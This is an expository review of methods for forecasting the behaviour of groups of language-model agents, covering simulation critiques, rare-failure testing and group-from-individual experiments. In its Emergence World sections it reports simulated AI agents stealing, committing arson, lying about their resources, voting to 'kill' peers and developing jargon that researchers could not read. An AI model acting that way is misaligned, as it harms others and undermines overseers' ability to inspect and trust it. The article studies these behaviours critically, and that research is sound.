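Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for this kind. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Working out a cell's colour after 1,024 steps takes about a million updates if done step by step, but Rule 90 has a shortcut. The cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was black at the start.

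Rule 110 has no such general shortcut. Matthew Cook proved that it can run any computer program encoded in its starting row. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up every program, and computer scientists have proved that some programs cannot be sped up in this way. Wolfram's broader claim that irreducibility is common in nature remains a conjecture.

In *More really is different* (2009), whose title refers to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, Mile Gu and colleagues proved a stronger result. They showed that no procedure can calculate the average opinion for every infinite Ising grid at zero temperature, even from complete knowledge of its parts. At zero temperature, the group settles into the arrangement with the lowest energy. They chose the influences between neighbours so that each successive row of this arrangement was the next step of a cellular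 automaton. The grid then contains the entire history of a computation. Large-scale properties such as the average opinion can depend on whether that computation ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

The proof needs an infinite grid without noise. A deterministic group of 100 agents with two options each has only 2^100 states, so it must eventually repeat one. Running it until then would answer any question about its behaviour, but could take too long to be useful. Noise also tends to destroy such delicate computations. The result matters more for agents that write and run code, because a swarm of them can run any program that fits in its memory. No general method can forecast all such swarms much faster than running them.

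In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram that a forecaster rarely needs every detail. They grouped cells into blocks, described each block by a single colour, and searched for a simple rule that the blocks obey exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110.

Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. The resulting patterns look irregular. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block is full if all three are black. Three steps later, a block is full only if it and the blocks on both sides were full before. A stretch of full blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps, so we can calculate when it will disappear without simulating the cells.

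This forecast is exact but leaves out nearly everything. If the starting colours are random, one block in eight is full at first and only one in 512 after three steps. From then on the coarse rule mostly predicts, correctly, that there are no full blocks, and it gives no information about the irregular patterns everywhere else. An order parameter such as a swarm's average opinion has the same limitation, since a forecaster might predict it well and still not know whether one of the agents will leak a password. A coarse forecast helps with safety only if the coarse description includes the dangerous event.

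### Agents that run on language models

Modellers can now describe a person or a role in a prompt and use a language model to generate the agent's actions, instead of writing each agent's rules by hand. Concordia, a library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, adds a "game master", another language model that takes each agent's proposed action and determines what happens. AgentSociety, from Tsinghua University, simulated the daily lives of more than 10,000 agents and used them to study polarisation, universal basic income and hurricanes. OASIS imitates social platforms such as X and Reddit, including their recommendation systems, with up to a million agents.

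Agents built on language models can respond to an argument, a rumour or a new tool that the modeller did not plan for. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) point out that a classical agent has to apply its rule at every step, while a language-model agent can also decline to act. They also argue that groups of these agents are unusually easy to inspect, because the agents communicate in ordinary language and researchers can read their messages or ask them why they acted. But they insist that a result counts only if it still holds when incidental details of the software change.

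Cost makes that hard to check. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins et al., 2025) notes that the number of model calls can grow with the square of the group size. If every pair talks once per round, 100 agents have 4,950 conversations and 1,000 agents have 499,500. Some researchers save money by using surrogate models fitted to recordings of a group. Companies also withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

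Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that used such simulations to represent human behaviour. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Most relied on a single run, and none did an adequate sensitivity analysis. Even careful comparisons with real data often measured the wrong thing. For example, modellers who wanted to know how a platform's algorithm affects its users checked whether simulated posts resembled real ones in style, although the answer depends on when and how users react to one another. OASIS did worse on those reactions, as its agents followed an initial like or dislike more strongly than people do.

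Language models also create a problem that older simulations did not have, because a model may have been trained on accounts of the event it simulates and may reproduce the outcome from that training. A match with history is then not a held-out test, even if the modeller never used the historical data.

The agents may also be too similar. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes an "average persona", meaning that language models tend to vary less in their behaviour than a real population does. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that giving the agents different personalities does not fully solve this. An example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why variety matters. Suppose each of 100 people will join a riot once enough others have joined, and this threshold is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second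 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If everyone instead has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody starts. A simulation can therefore represent the average person exactly and still fail to predict the riot.

Defenders of the method mostly accept these problems but think they can be solved. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that language-model simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) concedes that every scientific method is sensitive to its details, but argues that other fields have developed standard checks and this one has not. It calls for few checks when a simulation only suggests hypotheses and many when it informs policy. Some developers promise far more. The makers of MiroFish, a popular open-source simulator, advertise it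 as "Predicting Anything", and House of Ethics' *The MiroFish Mirage?* objects that nobody has shown that such artificial societies resemble real ones.

Part of the criticism doesn't apply when the group to be predicted consists of AI agents. A developer can simulate a swarm with the same model that will run in it, so the model doesn't need to imitate people well. But the lack of repeated runs and sensitivity tests is just as serious a problem, and so is any difference between the simulated tools, prompts and surroundings and the real ones.

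Ye and colleagues measured how much a prompt's layout can affect cooperation. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt always described the agents as strategic and wanting to maximise their own payoff, and only the layout of this description varied. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The layout made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences.

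Other changes had much smaller effects. Displaying the history of the game differently usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, doubling the number of recommended posts from five to ten raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54% to 57%. Ye and colleagues call the large shifts a butterfly effect, but the experiment is not evidence of chaos, because they compared different designs and did not measure how fast two nearly identical runs diverge. It is hard to guess which details matter, so a forecast for a swarm running on one model and prompt needs a new test when either changes.

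### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared whole societies that ran on different models. The company Emergence, where the researchers work, published the study in May. It simulated five towns, four using a single model each and the fifth using a mixture. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and ran for 15 days. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive and could pass laws if 70% of voters agreed. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

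| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes committed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

These are Emergence's own counts. Akkil and colleagues analyse 237 violations for the mixed town, not 352, although both figures are supposed to cover punches, thefts and arson.

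The differences are striking, but Akkil and colleagues say only that they ran each town "several times", and they report one representative run for each. They found that the numbers varied between runs while the general outcome stayed the same. If "several" meant five, an outcome with a 45% chance of occurring in each run would still fail to appear in any of them about 5% of the time, so five identical results could not rule out that nearly half of all Claude towns go differently. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models or draw causal conclusions. The comparison was also uneven, since three of the models were small, cheap versions and Claude Sonnet was not Anthropic's cheapest line.

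They also suggest that early behaviour could predict the final outcome, because the towns had clearly diverged within a week. But by then two of the five towns were extinct or nearly so, and for those two this is closer to describing the outcome than predicting it. A proper test would fix a prediction rule using some runs, then apply it to the first few days of other runs.

A more important question for safety is whether agents in the mixed town behave worse when they live with badly behaved ones. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but three in the mixed town, and Emergence concluded that safe agents can learn unsafe habits from others. The evidence is thin, because all three crimes came from a single agent in one reported run, in which the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in total. Grok agents changed much more and in the opposite direction, committing crimes in 4.6%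 of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Even agents running on the same model in the same town differed widely, with the three Gemini agents committing crimes in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off when, Emergence reports, seven of the ten agents had died. It may have levelled off because the agents committing the crimes were dead. This is a simpler explanation than those Akkil and colleagues suggest, which are that the behaviour had reached its limit or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. Two Gemini agents had committed 91% of the crimes, and according to Verdict, one agent voted to remove both itself and its partner after the two had turned to arson.

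Which town looks safest also depends on what researchers count. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18. Most came from agents who begged for credits while claiming to have none. Another language model had searched the logs for lies, and Akkil and colleagues checked its results against records of what had happened. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 suspected lies in the mixed town, and some of the rest were true reports of crimes. Relying on the automatic count would have greatly overstated how much agents lied there.

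In September 2026 the company released a second study with newer models. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that it lasted 16 days and added staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley does not say how many times each world ran. Testing whether the shocks caused this behaviour would also require matching worlds without them.

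La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports the more surprising result that the agents developed a jargon the researchers could not follow. The share of messages the researchers failed to understand reached about 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world, but usually stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. If this holds up, Najarro and colleagues' argument that these groups are easy to inspect may apply only to short runs or certain models. The Grok world again died out on the fourth day, this time with a newer version of the model, which is slight evidence that some outcomes are repeatable.

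Emergence has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI agents and the software to coordinate them. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the May results to argue that companies need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, or mathematical proof of what a system can and cannot do. But the company released the prompts, logs and settings from the first study so that others can repeat it. Until someone does, the study mainly shows that outcomes for the whole town can differ greatly between models, and it does not establish how often each outcome occurs.

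### Disasters too rare to appear in tests

Simulation is least informative about the events that matter most for safety, because these are usually rare. Suppose each run of a swarm ends in disaster with probability p. The chance of seeing no disaster in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a disaster, this limit is 0.99%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If customers run the swarm 10,000 times a year, a rate at that limit would mean almost 100 disasters. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Three hundred 15-day simulations like Emergence World, run one after another, would take more than 12 years.

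The runs must also be independent. Three hundred agents in one simulation count as a single run because they react to one another. The limit applies only to the tested conditions, so 300 clean runs with ten agents reveal little about a thousand agents or a different prompt.

*Importance sampling* makes disasters more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose 100 agents choose A or B by tossing fair coins, and a disaster needs at least 80 of them to choose A. This happens about once in 1.8 billion runs. A simulator can instead make each agent choose A with probability 0.8, so that the disaster occurs in more than half of all runs. Each disaster then counts not as 1 but as

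weight = probability of this run with fair coins / probability of this run with biased coins

For a run with exactly 80 A's, the weight is about 4 × 10^−9. The average of these weights over all runs, with other runs counting as zero, estimates the true rate. A thousand biased runs typically estimate it to within about 7%, and ordinary simulation would need roughly 350 billion runs for the same accuracy.

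The method works less well on long runs of language-model agents. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for every choice in it. If 1,000 choices each change the weight by about 20% up or down, typical weights differ by factors of several hundred, and a few runs dominate the average. Researchers also have to know how disasters happen in order to make them more likely in the simulation. If they make one route to disaster more likely but miss a second, the estimate may look precise but be far too low.

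*Splitting*, which avoids the weights, saves the states of the runs that have come closest to disaster, restarts many copies from them, and repeats. If there are six stages on the way to disaster, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage goes on to the next, the overall rate is one in a million, but each stage is easy to observe. This suits software agents, which a developer can copy and restart, but it requires a good measure of how close a run is to disaster.

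*Adversarial search* looks for any conditions that cause a failure, rather than estimating the failure rate. Suppose that in a group of 100 agents, only one particular pair can start a harmful cascade by adopting a behaviour first. Testing 100 different random pairs would find that pair about 2% of the time, and testing all 4,950 pairs would always find it. If the cascade needs a particular set of ten agents, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, which is too many to test, so the search has to choose which ones to try. It might keep the sets that caused the largest partial cascades and vary them, or use another AI model to propose attacks.

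Finding a disaster in a search shows that it is possible, but not that it is likely. If the search finds none, that is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system, partly addresses the question of likelihood by rewarding the search for finding failures that are probable as well as harmful. Any such search may also find failures that occur only because of errors in the simulator, so the developer has to replay each failure with the real agents before counting it as a danger.

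## Experiments that predict a group from measurements of single agents

Running a large group of language-model agents thousands of times is expensive, so several teams have tried to predict what a group will do without running it. They measure how one agent responds to each situation it could face in the group, then calculate what many such agents will do together.

To measure a response, a researcher writes a prompt that describes a situation, such as one where three of an agent's ten contacts have shared a post, and asks whether the agent will share it too. The researcher sends the prompt to the model a few hundred times, and the fraction of "yes" replies estimates the probability that an agent in that situation will share the post. Estimates for all the relevant situations replace the behavioural rule that a Boids programmer would know in advance. The researcher uses them in a theory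 or a simulation that needs little computing power to make a forecast, then runs a full population of language-model agents to check it.

This is much harder with people, whose responses are difficult to measure and may differ between the laboratory and everyday life. Baumann and Starnini point out that a language model responds to a given prompt the same way in a test as in a population. The measurements can also be precise, since 200 replies per situation give a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. But agents in the group may respond to something that the test prompts left out.

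### Following the majority

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) studied a very simple case. An agent received a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each one supported, and then chose which option to support itself. It had no memory, and the prompt did not ask it to agree with the others. The options were the letters k and z rather than "yes" and "no", because models strongly preferred "yes". The researchers also swapped the letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

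For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing A approximately followed

P(A) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

where m is the average opinion of the group. This is the Ising rule with J = 1 and no private leaning, so one number, β, describes each model. De Marzo and colleagues call it the *majority force*. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

Because every agent sees every other, the mean-field equation applies, and a lasting majority can form only if β is above 1. Unanimity needs a stronger force. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. There is less than one dissenter on average only if

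β > ½ ln N

This threshold is 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, a large group becomes unanimous only through a rare coincidence, and the average time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. Each of these models therefore has a critical size, above which its agents are unlikely ever to agree completely. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The weakening does not seem to come from trouble with long lists, because the models did about equally well at simple counting for lists of any length.

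Full groups of 50 agents mostly behaved as expected from these numbers. In 20 runs with about ten updates per agent, GPT-4 Turbo always reached unanimity and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B, whose critical size is below 50, moved towards agreement without reaching it. There is less evidence for large groups, with only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Critical size rose with a model's score on a test of general knowledge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an exception, so this trend is a poor guide to current models.

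A forecaster who measures β in a small group and assumes that it stays the same as the group grows may therefore predict agreement that never happens. The forecaster can avoid this error by measuring β at the full group size, since one prompt can list 1,000 imaginary agents as easily as real ones.

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Giordano De Marzo describing the set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals or rewards to make agreement easier. Dolan also reports on a later study by De Marzo and others, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which tested nine models on 100 pairs of real opinions about topics such as environmental policy. Each agent combined majority-following with its own leaning, like h in the Ising model. Groups of 50 often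 kept a position that their members disfavoured for long periods because early interactions had happened to produce a majority for it. The Ising group that kept its B majority until h passed 0.21 was stuck in the same way. A forecaster who has measured both the leaning and the majority force therefore also needs to know where the group starts.

### Agreeing on a word

Memory makes an agent harder to describe because its response depends on its past as well as its present surroundings. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by limiting each agent's memory to its last five encounters. They used a version of the naming game in which two randomly chosen agents simultaneously pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains the rules,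 the goal of maximizing its points, and the record of its recent encounters. The prompt does not mention a wider group, so any agreement across the group is a by-product of agreement between pairs.

Each encounter has four possible results, because each of the two agents may pick either word. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memory states. For each state, Flint and colleagues read the probability of the two words from the model's internal scores for its next word, which is faster than sampling hundreds of replies. The table of these probabilities is a surrogate for the agent, and a simulation can look up the probabilities in it without querying the model again. The researchers made tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, using 11 pairs of words that are prone to social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

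They then compared the words that groups of 24 agents settled on in 1,000 simulations with an agent's preference before its first encounter. Some groups amplified their members' preference. Others developed a strong preference although their members started out neutral, or settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. With "her" and "his", single agents of the four models had nearly identical preferences, yet groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 tended towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama towards "his".

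These results make sense because the initial preference is only one entry in a table of 1,365, and it matters only until an agent has had its first encounter. The other entries determine how the agent reacts to agreement and disagreement, and testing a single agent without a history doesn't measure them. In a simpler naming game, where agents have a fixed bias that doesn't depend on memory, the group can amplify the bias but can't create or reverse one.

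The number of agents mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 always. A word that gets ahead by luck in a small group soon fills most agents' memories, whereas luck averages out in a large group and the systematic tendencies in the table determine the outcome.

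The group size above which the outcome was certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White"). For Llama with "straight" and "gay", the group reversed the individual preference only if it had at least six agents. A developer who tested four agents would therefore have expected the wrong word from a group of 24.

For an unlimited number of agents, chance disappears and an equation gives the outcome. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k. Then

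rate of change of x_k = −x_k + sum over i and j of x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The sum counts the agents that arrive in state k, and −x_k removes those that have an encounter there. Complete agreement on a word is a fixed point if agents that remember only that word always repeat it.

To find out whether such an agreement would last, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025, preprint) calculated what happens when a few agents deviate from it. The deviations die out if the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations is negative, and grow if it is positive. For Llama with "American" and "Mexican", the eigenvalue is 0.297 for agreement on "American" and −0.294 for agreement on "Mexican", so only "Mexican" can last in a large group. With "less" and "more", both values are positive, and large Llama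 groups indeed never agreed. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", both are negative, so either agreement could last. But every agent starts with an empty memory, so a very large group always starts from the same point and ends at "African".

The results for thousands of agents come from the tables, and the researchers could check them against real language-model groups only at smaller sizes. For each of 64 memory states, they compared the table with 1,000 written replies. They found a significant difference in four states, and chance alone would produce about three. The tables' predictions also closely matched the behaviour of full groups in three comparisons, but with 20 to 50 runs per group size, these could have missed errors of several percentage points. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups still developed stronger biases, but the researchers have not yet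 established whether reversals also occur. All the groups used a single model, and any agent could meet any other.

### When chance decides the outcome

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) asks how weak a bias can be before chance determines which word a group adopts. In the model, each agent has a probability of using each word. A random speaker says one word, drawn from its probabilities, and a random listener shifts its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards always using that word. Because agents transmit only a word, one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next, and the group drifts towards agreement. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*, by analogy with genetic drift. If agents could transmit their exact probabilities, a neutral group would stay neutral.

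Now suppose that a slight bias multiplies a speaker's odds of saying one word by e^h. If the group starts out neutral, that word wins with a probability of roughly

P(win) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

If α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, a speaker that would otherwise be neutral says the favoured word 50.25% of the time, a bias that few tests of single agents would detect. The favoured word wins 62% of the time with ten agents and more than 99% of the time with 100. Luck mostly determines which word wins when N is well below α/h, which is 20 here. Luck matters more when α is higher, because each arbitrary choice then has more influence. It matters less when a message contains several words drawn this way, as it would in a larger group.

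Experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the general pattern. Groups of 2 to 32 agents chose among three made-up words, and the number of conversations they needed to agree grew roughly with the square of the group size, as the model predicts. This experiment had only five runs for each group size. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Tanaka fitted α to the behaviour of groups, so these are not predictions from measurements of single agents.

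The formula might still help extend results from small groups to large ones, but this can go wrong. When fitted to Flint and colleagues' ten-agent result for "White" and "African", it predicts that "White" will win about once in 12,600 runs with 100 agents. In their simulations, "White" won about once in 50. Their game has different rules, so this does not refute Tanaka, but anyone who used the formula to show that an unwanted outcome was negligible would have been badly wrong.

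Larger groups became more predictable in both naming games, but in the majority experiment by De Marzo and colleagues they stopped reaching agreement. An agent in the naming games responds to a handful of recent partners regardless of group size, while an agent in the majority experiment reads a list that grows with the group, and its response weakens as the list gets longer. Before extrapolating to a larger swarm, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether the information each agent sees changes with swarm size.

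### Sharing posts on a network

Agents on a network have different numbers of contacts, so members of one group face many different situations. Baumann and Starnini studied 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent received a description of a social media user who wants to maximise engagement, a post, and how many of the accounts that user follows had supported it. The agent then had to answer yes or no on whether to share the post. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". The networks were a sparse random one with an average of two contacts per agent, a denser random one with an average of five, and one with hubs, with an average of about six and a maximum of 155.

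The researchers measured f(s, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when s of its k contacts have shared it. They sent 200 queries for every possible s at 147 values of k, which came to about two million queries per post.

The earlier discussion of hubs left open whether agents respond to the number or the proportion of their contacts who have adopted. For these agents, neither alone determined how likely they were to share a post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, an agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, the probability reached one half when about six of them (30%) had shared the post, but with 152 contacts it took 12 to 18 (8% to 12%).

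The choice of post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of 0.82 for the gun post and at most 0.23 for the other posts.

An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so a forecast has to add up its chances. The probability that it has shared by the time s contacts have is

F(s, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(s, k))

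For example, if the probability of sharing is 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, the probability that the agent has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

To get from agents to cascades, Baumann and Starnini used a theory that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Watts's condition shows whether a cascade can grow from a single adopter, while this theory gives its final size for any starting share ρ₀. Let q be the probability that a random link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. Then

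q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) × sum over k of (kP(k)/z) A(k, q)

As before, P(k) is the fraction of agents with k contacts, and z is the average number of contacts. A(k, q) is the average of F(s, k) when each of the agent's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. This average leaves out the contact at the near end of the link because the post has to reach the agent by another route. Repeated substitution, starting from q = 0, solves this equation as it did the mean-field equation for m. The same average over all k contacts, weighted by P(k), gives the final fraction of agents that share the post.

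Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares once two of them have. The equation becomes

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)(3q² − 2q³)

If 11% of agents share at the start, q settles at about 0.22 and the post reaches 30% of the group. If 12% share at the start, q rises to 1 and everyone shares. The tipping point is exactly one ninth (about 11.1%), where the solution with a small q disappears in a fold bifurcation.

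The forecasts matched the full populations well. On the denser random network, the starting share needed to reach half the agents ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% across the four posts in the full populations, compared with 5.8% to 21.1% in theory. On the hub network, the ranges were 5.6% to 14.7% in the full populations and 4.4% to 13.3% in theory. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences near tipping points to the limited size of the groups. The theory also explained why only the gun post jumped abruptly on the sparse network, reaching 73% of agents from a starting share of about 1.6%. Agents there have few contacts, and one sharing contact is often enough to make an agent share this post.

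### What happens when the forecast ignores contacts

Measuring an agent's response at every number of contacts takes a lot of work, so the researchers tried simpler forecasts. One averages the measured responses over all the numbers of contacts found in the network. Another applies the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent, which is similar to using a measurement from one large group. An agent with 10 contacts, 2 of which share, can then be treated like one with 31 sharing contacts out of 155 (the same share) or 2 out of 155 (the same number).

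The table gives the difference between each simpler forecast and the full one, in percentage points of the population, averaged over the four posts and a range of starting shares.

| Simpler forecast | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over numbers of contacts | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| Large group, same share | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| Large group, same number | 29 | 48 | 59 |

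With matching by share, every post reached at least half the network from a starting share of only 0.5%, while with matching by number, posts hardly spread. Two forecasters with perfect measurements of the same large group could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same network, depending on which method they used.

The average did badly on the hub network because it gave every number of contacts equal weight, however few agents had that number. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but 94% of the weight in the average, and a smaller share of their contacts was enough to persuade them. The plain average is therefore a weak baseline. The mean error over all posts and networks fell from 14 points to 9 when each response was weighted by the number of agents it applied to, and to 7.6 when it was weighted by how often links led to those agents. For some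 posts, however, both weightings increased the error.

The researchers also could not find a correction factor that depends only on the network. The averaged forecast usually predicted too much spread, but for the gun post on the sparse network it predicted far too little and missed the jump. Small mistakes grow near a tipping point. If each additional sharer leads to G others on average, the total effect of one mistake is 1 + G + G² + …, or 1/(1 − G). The mistake doubles at G = 0.5 and becomes ten times larger at G = 0.9. The forecast of whether a post will take off is therefore the most sensitive to measurement errors.

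### Why the forecasts had to match

Much of the success was guaranteed, because each decision in the full population was a separate query that contained only the post, s and k, and the researchers had already measured the response to exactly those queries. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that agreement is "expected" here. The match confirms that the cascade theory works on these networks and that the measurements were precise enough, but it is weak evidence about agents that remember earlier events or read one another's arguments.

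Flint and colleagues' tables have the same advantage, since they cover everything in the prompt that could change an agent's choice. De Marzo and colleagues reduced each model's response at a given group size to one number, so their prediction was less certain to work, but the number still indicated which groups would agree.

Even with such simple agents, the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. On both random networks, the result for the full population was closer to the averaged forecast than to the forecast that was expected to be more accurate. The agents' social behaviour probably didn't cause this mismatch, because the prompts were the same in the measurements and the simulations. A measurement error or a difference in procedure seems more plausible.

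The tipping points may not carry over to other agents, because they come from one small model and one prompt. The researchers did not test whether the unusual response to the gun post persists when the wording changes, and Ye and colleagues' experiments on cooperation suggest that even the prompt's layout could matter. When the model declined to take a position five times in a row, the researchers replaced its reply with a coin toss. This does not bias the comparison, because the same rule applied throughout, but a real agent that declined would not share the post.

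The number of queries also limits the method. The measurements for one post take about 2.4 million queries, roughly as many as 1,200 full simulation runs on one network if each run queries every agent twice. The method saves queries when the same measurements are reused to forecast other networks whose agents have similar numbers of contacts. The measurements may not cover a network that develops a larger hub, and the number of queries they require rises with the square of the largest number of contacts.

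Longer memory requires even more measurements. In the naming game, extending an agent's memory from five encounters to ten would raise the number of states from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. Agents that write freely to one another can meet more situations than anyone could list. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding details such as personality and history one at a time until the forecast matches the full simulation. The gap remaining at each step would measure how predictable that agent design is, but finding the gap requires running the full group.

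## Experiments that predict a group from recordings of its past

A forecaster can record many whole groups instead of measuring single agents, fit a short rule to what the groups' members did, and use that rule to forecast new groups. The recordings contain the situations that arise, so nobody has to list them in advance. The main risk is that the rule overfits the recordings.

### Ten thousand recorded groups

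Batu El and colleagues took this approach in *Physics of Agents*, using more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Each group spent eight rounds on one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". Each agent in the political groups played a person with a particular background, while each agent in the mathematics groups had the worked solution to a different problem.

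Each agent had three or four contacts on average, some friendly and some unfriendly. In every round it voted five times, took the majority as its opinion, and wrote a two-sentence message giving that opinion and a reason. It then read its contacts' latest messages in two lists, one from sources it tended to agree with and one from sources it tended to disagree with. El and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied a lot, so their results apply to contested questions. They could not have learned how agents influence one another from a group that agreed from the start.

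The rule they fitted extends the Ising model of opinions. An agent picks option A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

h = β₀(F + U) + β₊F − β₋U + g

F is the number of the agent's friendly contacts on A minus the number on B, and U is the same difference for its unfriendly contacts. The three couplings are the pull of any contact (β₀), the extra pull of a friendly one (β₊) and the push of an unfriendly one (β₋). The agent's private leaning, g, depends on numerical summaries of its persona and the question, so the rule also works for new questions.

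A friendly contact therefore has a total weight of β₀ + β₊, and an unfriendly one β₀ − β₋. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, these weights were 3.00 and −0.47. If an agent with no private leaning has one friendly and two unfriendly contacts, all favouring A, then h is 3.00 − 0.94 = 2.06 and the agent picks A 89% of the time. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the weight of an unfriendly contact was positive, so agents moved towards the opinions of unfriendly contacts too, but less strongly than towards those of friendly ones. Groups tended towards agreement because there was little to keep two camps apart.

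### How accurate the forecasts were

El and colleagues fitted the rule on half the questions and tested it on the other half. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the four groups of switching and staying agents described earlier. A forecast that no agent switches scores 50% on this measure. A forecast that always names the more common answer also scores 50%, although with Llama on political statements it is right 87% of the time.

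The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across four models, both question types, and both familiar and new random networks.

| Forecast | One step ahead (%) | Rollout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 53–65 |
| Private leanings only | 45–61 | 45–61 |
| Mean-field | 54–74 | 55–68 |
| Network, one coupling | 50–78 | 48–69 |
| Network, three couplings | 75–86 | 61–77 |

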